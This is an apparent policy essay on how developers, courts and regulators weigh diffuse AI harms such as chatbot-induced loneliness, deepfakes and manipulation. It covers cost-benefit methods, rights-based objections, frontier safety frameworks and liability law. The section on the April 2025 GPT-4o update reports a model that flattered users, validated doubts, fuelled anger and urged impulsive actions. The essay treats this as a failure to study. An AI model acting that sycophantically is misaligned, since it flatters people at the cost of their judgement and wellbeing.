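The current US administration has cut back on pricing the benefits of rules. The White House budget office withdrew its 2023 guidance and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) explains that the withdrawn guidance generally strengthened the case for regulation, such as by giving more weight to future benefits, and that opponents of strict regulation disliked it. The White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled Unleashing American Energy* (2025) told agencies that occasions for pricing greenhouse gas emissions "will be few to none".

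The Cato Institute describes two further changes. A comparison of costs with cost savings has in effect replaced the benefit-cost test for new rules. An October 2025 memo dropped the requirement that agencies do an analysis when they repeal a rule that is unlawful on its face.

In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reports that the change was part of a rule that weakened limits on power plant turbines. The agency said its past practice had given the public "false precision and confidence", as quoted in Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). It will count emissions without pricing their effects until it trusts its models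 enough to do so. But Salata Institute's *Ignoring Lifesaving When Regulating Air Pollution* points out that emissions alone are almost no guide to health effects, which depend on who breathes the pollution.

The agency's head, Lee Zeldin, wrote that the agency would still consider lives saved when setting limits, according to ABC News (2026). Kip Viscusi called using a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented", Newsday reported.

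False precision is a fault, and the usual remedy is to report a range. Leaving out the estimate can be worse, because the harm then counts as zero. An agency that won't price the health effects of fine particles, which researchers have studied for decades, is unlikely to price loneliness.

### Scores and their hidden prices

Some regulators would rather avoid money and score each harm, as in the think tank SCSP's scale from 1 to 5. Suppose a regulator has time to investigate one of two products and scores them like this:

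| | Companion chatbot | Image generator |
|---|---|---|
| Severity for each person harmed | 2 | 5 |
| Number of people harmed | 5 | 2 |
| Difficulty of undoing the harm | 2 | 3 |
| Total with equal weights | 9 | 10 |
| Total if the number of people counts double | 14 | 12 |

With equal weights the image generator ranks first, but doubling one weight puts the chatbot first. Equal weights are also a choice. If each extra point for the number of people means ten times as many, then 2 points stand for 1,000 people when 5 stand for a million. The first two rows add up to 7 for both products, so severe harm to 1,000 people counts the same as mild harm to a million, an exchange rate of 1,000 to 1 that the regulator has set, probably without noticing.

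If cost is one of the scores, the table contains a price as well. Suppose each point of cost stands for £10 million, each point of distress stands for 50,000 distressed users, and distress has twice the weight of cost. The regulator will then accept up to £20 million in costs to lower the distress score by one point:

*£20,000,000 / 50,000 = £400 per user*

This is the same price at which the loneliness safeguard was worth its cost, but nobody looking at the scores would know that the regulator had chosen that price.

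A regulator can still use a panel's severity scores to decide which product to investigate first. The scores may be quite reliable, since Kahneman and colleagues' mock jurors agreed far more about how outrageous a defendant's conduct was than about how many dollars to award. To decide whether a harm outweighs a product's benefits, the regulator also needs exchange rates between the two, and should publish them.

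### Goods that money can't measure

A deeper objection is that some goods have no price. Philosophers call two goods incommensurable if no common scale can measure both. Joseph Raz proposed a test in 1986. Suppose someone can't say whether they would be better off with a close friendship or with £50,000. If the two were equal in value, £50,100 would be better than the friendship. If the person still can't say which is better at £50,100, the two were never equal, and a more careful survey won't find a price. Raz added that refusing to trade a friend for money is part of what friendship is.

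One reply is that people make such choices all the time, for example when they move away from their friends for a better-paid job. Rowell agrees with Raz that exchanging one good for another doesn't prove that the two share a scale, but insists that what people would pay can still guide a budget. This approach works for birdsong and probably for many mild harms, but less well for dignity, which Rowell concedes might lose its value if someone exchanged it for money.

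If the objection holds for lost friendships, the decision to release a companion chatbot may have no single right answer. Within some range of prices per friendship, neither releasing it nor withholding it would be a mistake, and a slightly cheaper safeguard or slightly larger subscription income would not settle the choice. A named person would have to make the decision and defend it. Break-even analysis would still help outside that range. Few people would oppose a safeguard that breaks even at £4 per friendship saved, and few would support one that breaks even only at £4 million.

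### Rights as limits

Other critics accept that a harm may have a price but deny that this entitles anyone to inflict it for the sake of greater benefits. In 1974, Robert Nozick described rights as limits on what people may do to one another, whatever good would come of it. Ronald Dworkin called them trumps over the general welfare. On this view, a company can't justify a sexual deepfake of a woman by adding up the enjoyment of the men who look at it, however many there are. The EU's nudification ban is roughly a limit of this kind.

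Recognising a right against a harm would change a deployment decision more than any adjustment to the harm's price. Suppose a filter costs £50 million and prevents sexual deepfakes whose harm is valued at £10 million. A cost-benefit analysis would favour releasing the image generator without the filter. If the people depicted have a right not to appear in such images, the developer must install the filter or withhold the product, and may consider cost only when choosing between equally effective filters.

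No filter catches everything. If a right forbids even a tiny risk of violation, nobody may release an image generator or drive a car, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and cost is bound to affect the answer. Rights can also conflict, as when a filter blocks a satirist's picture of a politician.

Rights are also a poor fit for harms that people choose to risk. An adult who signs up for a companion chatbot and becomes slightly lonelier has a weak claim that the company violated their rights, unless the company hid the danger. A child has a stronger claim. For persuasive systems, a right not to be deceived would forbid secret political instructions even if they hardly moved anyone's views, which is what Velez and colleagues found. No valuation method would support that ban, because there would be almost no effect to price.

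### Many small harms against one grave one

At the prices used earlier, a teenager's death is valued at £5.2 million, the same as 42,000 users each losing a tenth of a point of life satisfaction for 28 days. Many people would say that no number of slightly lonelier months could be as bad as a death. T. M. Scanlon defended this intuition in 1998 with the case of Jones, a technician trapped in a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing Jones at once would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him at once however many people are watching, because we should compare his complaint with each viewer's separately, and no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong.

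Suppose a chatbot safeguard would prevent one such death a year but would take £60 worth of enjoyment from each of 100,000 users. The lost enjoyment is worth £6 million in total, so the safeguard fails a cost-benefit test, but on Scanlon's view the developer must still adopt it.

Alastair Norcross replies that we already let small benefits outweigh deaths. A lower speed limit would save lives, but most people think delaying millions of drivers is reason enough not to impose one. Johann Frick defends such policies by considering each person's prospects beforehand. If all 100,000 users face the same 1 in 100,000 chance of being the one who dies, removing that risk is worth £52 to each, so each has reason to keep the £60 instead.

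That defence depends on who bears the risk. If it falls entirely on 1,000 severely depressed teenagers, the safeguard is worth £5,200 to each of them and nothing to the other 99,000 users. The developer can then no longer tell those teenagers that the gamble was in their interest. For companion chatbots the risk is probably spread very unevenly, so this seems a good reason to require the safeguard, at least for users who show signs of crisis.

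Alex Voorhoeve has proposed a compromise in which smaller harms count only if they are serious enough to compare with the gravest one at stake. A thousand lost limbs might then outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could. It is hard to say which harms are serious enough, because most people would agree that one death is less bad than many cases of paralysis, that one case of paralysis is less bad than many lost limbs, and so on down to headaches. Anyone who accepts every step has to accept that enough headaches outweigh a death.

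None of this counts against adding up small harms to the same person. Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each increase a victim's pain imperceptibly but together leave the victim in agony. Ten apps that each make the same user slightly lonelier could together do that user serious harm. Scanlon's objection also matters little when the losses and gains are both small, as when each user suffers £2 worth of distress and gains £3 worth of enjoyment.

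Scanlon's view makes the most difference when a product affects a few people gravely and everybody else mildly, and it doesn't always favour caution. If a companion chatbot made 10 million users slightly lonelier but prevented even a few suicides a year, his view would favour keeping it, while a cost-benefit total could easily favour withdrawing it.

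## How developers, courts and regulators weigh these harms

Developers make the first decision about an AI product, and the leading developers' release policies give these harms very little weight. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, set out which dangers require extra safeguards before release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act.

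| Text | What makes a harm severe enough | What can count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic damage running into hundreds of billions of dollars | Deaths, injuries and economic losses only |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident | Deaths, injuries and property losses only |
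| Anthropic's policy | Harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Any kind of harm on that scale, with no figures |
| Google's framework | "Severe harm", with no figure | Psychological and social harm too, if large enough |
| EU code | A significant impact on the EU market, for example through effects on health, rights or "the society as a whole" | Psychological and social harm too |

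A harm made up of many small losses can't reach California's threshold. If 10 million chatbot users each lost a tenth of a point of life satisfaction for 28 days, the loss would be worth about £1.2 billion, or $1.6 billion, at the Treasury's prices. None of it would count under SB 53. Even deaths count only if dozens of people die in the same incident, so a chatbot that contributed to 100 separate suicides in a year would probably stay below the threshold.

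The sensible purpose of a high bar is to stop everyday problems from distracting the people who check whether a model could help build a biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic both state that they deal with lesser harms elsewhere. But severity is only one of OpenAI's criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Loneliness that develops gradually would not be immediate and, with present surveys, quite possibly not measurable.

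Anthropic's policy comes closest to a cost-benefit test, since the company publishes risk reports that explain whether it thinks a model's benefits to the world justify its risks. But because the policy covers only catastrophic risks, the reports weigh all of a model's benefits against only some of its harms. Developers will hold a product back over harms they can't value in money if they fear those harms enough. For example, in November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

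### Where manipulation and emotional reliance are covered

OpenAI once treated persuasion as a possible catastrophic risk. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company had stopped doing so, and it now relies mainly on its usage rules and on monitoring. The EU code brought the subject back, because harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. (The code also gives public mental health as an example of a wider risk to consider.)

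OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian and European requirements, therefore covers "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including election interference. It sets three levels of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, on the grounds that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This reasoning has some merit, since Velez and colleagues found that an assistant with secret political instructions rarely got the chance to persuade anyone. But such monitoring is mostly aimed at customers who run propaganda campaigns, and it would not reveal that the model itself was shifting its users' opinions.

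Google has a threshold for manipulation, which it calls exploratory. A model crosses it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably result. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* lists psychological harm and damage to democracy as relevant harms, and Google DeepMind (2026) bases its tests on experiments with people. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a manipulation assessment with external testing. However, without a figure for "severe", outsiders can't work out how many people a model would have to influence to cross the threshold.

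Before release, Google also considers what rival models can already do. If an equally capable model is available with weaker safeguards, releasing another adds little risk. This is the right way to estimate the risk one product adds, but if every developer reasons this way, the first careless release lowers the standard for the rest.

Anthropic deals with manipulation mainly through rules for its customers. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gathers the bans on deceptive campaigns into one section, after state media outlets and commercial firms used Anthropic's model Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic can apply such a ban without estimating how many people a campaign misled.

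OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimated how many users were in crisis, also announced that the company would add emotional reliance to its standard safety testing for all future releases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives the first scores. Between August and October 2025, ChatGPT's default model improved from 0.507 to 0.976 on emotional reliance and from 0.273 to 0.926 on mental health, where 1 is perfect.

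Another AI model assigns these scores by checking whether each reply breaks OpenAI's rules on unhealthy attachment, so they do not measure how users feel. The test uses difficult conversations, so a score of 0.507 does not mean that half of ordinary replies were bad. A chatbot could also score 1 while its users ate dinner alone more often, because replies that follow the rules can still have that effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) adds mental health tests, but these use simulated users and so cannot measure loneliness either.

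### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI adopted some of these tests after a release went wrong. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them to please them. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. One likely cause was that OpenAI had begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

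Before the launch, OpenAI had this evidence:

| Evidence | Result | Favoured release? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | Yes |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version | Yes |
| Expert testers' impressions | Some said that the model "felt" slightly off | No |
| Test for sycophancy | None existed | – |

OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance, but that research played no part in its release decisions. When good scores conflicted with an unease that nobody had quantified, the company went with the scores, and it later called this "the wrong call".

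OpenAI's GPT‑4o update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday its sycophancy was obvious, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

Thumbs-up ratings have the same weakness as willingness to pay. Users who enjoy hearing that they are right will give a thumbs-up to a model that tells them so, and the company will record this as a benefit.

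OpenAI responded by promising to treat problems with personality, deception and similar issues as reasons to block a launch, based on rough indicators or testers' judgement if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional early trial for some releases. This seems better than inventing a monetary value for the harm of flattery, but it still requires some idea of how much concern should block a launch, and OpenAI decides that for itself.

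### Negligence and defective design

A court can impose a stricter standard afterwards. In negligence cases, it asks whether the company took reasonable care. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

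*take the precaution if B < P × L*

*B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the loss and *L* its size. If the precaution only makes the loss less likely, *P* is the reduction in probability.

The formula can turn a tester's unease into money. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the GPT-4o update would lower the life satisfaction of 500 million people by a hundredth of a point for four days. The loss would be

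*500,000,000 × 0.01 × 4/365 × £15,920 ≈ £870 million*

and *P × L* would be £87 million. Delaying the launch to investigate would then have been worth anything up to £87 million, if the investigation would have found the problem. These figures are invented, but no small trial could have ruled them out. By the earlier rule of thumb, detecting a hundredth of a point takes 640,000 people in each group.

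No court would award that £870 million, because the law doesn't compensate people for being very slightly less satisfied. A judge includes in *L* only losses that someone can claim, so a developer can pass the legal version of Hand's test while failing the economic one.

A claimant can also argue that the product's design was defective, which US courts judge by two main tests. The first asks whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test suits exploding bottles better than companion chatbots, because people who download an affectionate chatbot expect it to be affectionate. The second compares the design's risks with its benefits, and in many states the claimant must point to a reasonable alternative design. Research on chatbots could matter a great deal under this second test. Kirk and colleagues found that colder versions caused less attachment and were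 just as helpful, which is roughly what a claimant would need to show. However, the coldest version left more people feeling worse after saying goodbye.

The outcome of a case can depend on which side has to provide the evidence. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that once a claimant shows that a design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This rule makes sense for chatbots because the company has the usage records and can run the experiments.

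### Why liability falls short

Liability makes a developer count a harm only to the extent that it expects to pay for it. Suppose a chatbot does £100 worth of harm to each of a million users, and 1 in 100 of them recovers the full £100. The developer pays £1 million, or 1% of the £100 million total harm.

Now suppose a safeguard costing £10 million would prevent half the harm. It passes Hand's test easily, since it prevents £50 million worth. But the developer saves only

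*0.01 × £50,000,000 = £500,000*

in damages, so a company that thinks only of its legal bills would leave the safeguard out. Fear of bad publicity may fill part of the gap, though only for harms that users notice. Multiplying each award by 100 would fill all of it, but courts would have to know the share of victims who recover, and for diffuse harms nobody does.

Larger awards also fail against a company that can't pay them, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem. If a start-up with £30 million in assets has a 10% chance of causing £500 million in harm, the expected harm is £50 million, but the most it can expect to pay is £3 million. It also gains nothing from a safeguard that would reduce the harm from £500 million to £100 million, because either sum would bankrupt it. Character.AI's bankruptcy suggests that the worry is realistic for companion apps. Lawmakers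 could require developers to carry insurance, which would help if insurers charged less to companies with good safeguards. But insurers would need to price the harm themselves, and they have almost no claims to go on.

### Testing before release combined with liability

Regulation does not depend on victims coming forward, but a regulator usually knows less than the developer about how dangerous a product is. Shavell showed in 1984 that regulation and liability can work better together than either does alone. In a hypothetical example, a homework helper would do £4 million worth of harm without testing, and a companion app would do £40 million. Basic testing costs £1 million and halves the harm, while thorough testing costs £4 million and cuts it by three-quarters. The regulator can't tell which app is riskier, so it must apply one rule to both. Victims recover 40% of the harm in court.

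| Rule | Homework helper: testing plus remaining harm | Companion app: testing plus remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only | No testing, £4 million | Thorough testing, £14 million | £18 million |
| Thorough testing required, no liability | £5 million | £14 million | £19 million |
| Basic testing required, plus liability | Basic testing, £3 million | Thorough testing, £14 million | £17 million |

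Combining regulation with liability works best because the regulator can set a modest minimum and rely on the threat of lawsuits to push the riskier developer beyond it. Under liability alone, the homework helper's developer skips even basic testing because it would cost £1 million and save only £800,000 in damages.

This result depends on the 40% recovery rate. If victims recover only 10%, the companion app's developer stops at basic testing, because thorough testing would cost another £3 million and save it only £1 million. The total under the combined rule then rises to £24 million, and the regulator would do better to require every developer to test thoroughly. For diffuse harms the recovery rate is probably much lower still, so regulators have to rely almost entirely on the testing rule, even though it wastes money on the homework helper.

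### Psychological damage in the EU's new directive

The EU is about to make some of these claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants must show a defect, damage and a link between the two, but they don't have to prove negligence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the link, a court can presume either one if the claimant shows that it is likely. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence.

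The directive counts "medically recognised damage to psychological health" as personal injury. Under its preamble, a medical professional must certify the damage, which must affect the victim's general state of health and could require treatment. A user could therefore claim if a companion chatbot drove them into clinical depression, but not if they only saw friends less often and felt a little lonelier. Distress at appearing in a deepfake would qualify only if it became an illness, and under the preamble an invasion of privacy alone is not grounds for a claim. Misled users also have no claim unless the deception injures them.

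In the earlier example of a companion chatbot with a million users, the 2,000 users who became depressed lost health worth about £4 million, while the loss of life satisfaction across all users came to £122 million. Even if every depressed user won full compensation for lost health, the developer would pay for about 3% of the harm.

Requiring a diagnosis spares courts from assessing damages for millions of cases of low mood, and it gives judges firmer evidence than a claimant's word. But it also excludes the mild, widespread part of the harm from product liability, so only a regulator can deal with it.

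### Rules for companion chatbots

Several governments have begun to regulate AI companions directly. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) compares the rules in Australia, New York and California with OpenAI's own measures. It distinguishes measures that block access or content, those that address unhealthy relationships with chatbots, and those that hold providers accountable. Adopting any of these involves a judgement about how much weight to give the harm, though lawmakers rarely state it.

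| Approach | Valuation it assumes | Who supplies the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specific duties | The safeguard is worth its cost at every provider | Lawmakers beforehand, then providers' records |
| General duty of care | Someone can compare harm with cost case by case | Regulators or claimants, largely from providers' records |
| Approval before release | An untested product counts as harmful | The developer |
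| Recall or suspension | Continued use does more harm than withdrawal | The regulator |
| Age limits | Harm to children outweighs any benefit to them | Researchers, while users prove their age |

New York's law imposes much the same duties as California's SB 243. Reminding users that a companion chatbot is a machine imposes almost no burden, so it would be worthwhile even if it helped very few people. But these laws produce limited evidence. From July 2027, Californian providers must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number would rise if a chatbot upset more people, but also if the provider got better at noticing distress.

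Fraser and colleagues find that Australia's code is strong on blocking and accountability but could do more about harmful relationships, while the reverse is true of OpenAI's measures. They would combine the strengths of both and add an open-ended duty of care, because they see providers' power over users' emotional lives as the underlying problem. A general duty would cover harms that lawmakers didn't foresee, an advantage in a fast-changing market, but it would also bring back Hand's question of how much care is enough. The duty would do little about mild loneliness unless regulators decided roughly how much a lonely month matters, perhaps by publishing a price per WELLBY for providers to use.

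No major jurisdiction appears to require approval before a company can release an ordinary AI companion. Many countries do require it for medical devices, so a company that markets a chatbot as a treatment for depression may have to prove that it works, while a company that markets one as a friend doesn't. Companies can now sell companions whose effects are unknown, and an approval rule would delay those sales.

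Waiting for approval also delays any benefits. If a companion would raise the satisfaction of a million users by a tenth of a point, a year's delay would deprive them of a benefit worth about £1.6 billion. Approval could also miss smaller harms, because a trial as large as the French one would reliably detect only an average change of about 0.12 points or more. Requiring approval seems most justified for companions aimed at people who are already ill or isolated, where both the harm and the benefit are likely to be larger and trials can be smaller.

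Recalls need no trial before release. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people, and it fined the company €5 million in 2025. Developers can also withdraw software quickly, as OpenAI did with a flattering version of GPT-4o. But somebody has to notice the harm first. Users noticed the flattery within days because it was visible in the replies, but reading conversations would not reveal that users were gradually having fewer dinners with friends. The regulator also has to consider the grief a recall would cause users who are attached to the system. A developer could make recalls better informed by releasing each new version to a random half of its users first and surveying both halves.

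Age limits are a blunt way to weigh these harms because they treat everyone under the limit alike. Australia's code requires providers to check ages before a companion can produce certain sexual or self-harm content, and Character.AI closed open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. Suppose that, over a year, companions lower life satisfaction by a tenth of a point for 90% of a million teenage users and raise it by half a point for the other 10%, who have nobody else to talk to. A complete ban would raise the average by 0.04 points but take half a point from each of the 100,000 isolated teenagers. Lawmakers might still be right to choose a ban, since children can't judge the risk for themselves, but they would have little evidence to go on because the main trials of companionship have studied adults.

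Under every approach except approval, the regulator needs information that providers hold, though outsiders can supply some of it. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a test of 77 versions of leading models in more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users in crisis. Newer models responded much better to obvious emergencies but still sometimes had trouble with fiction and roleplay about suicide. Even this independent test used data and special access that the companies had agreed to provide. To learn whether real users are growing lonelier, a regulator will probably have to require providers to run an experiment.
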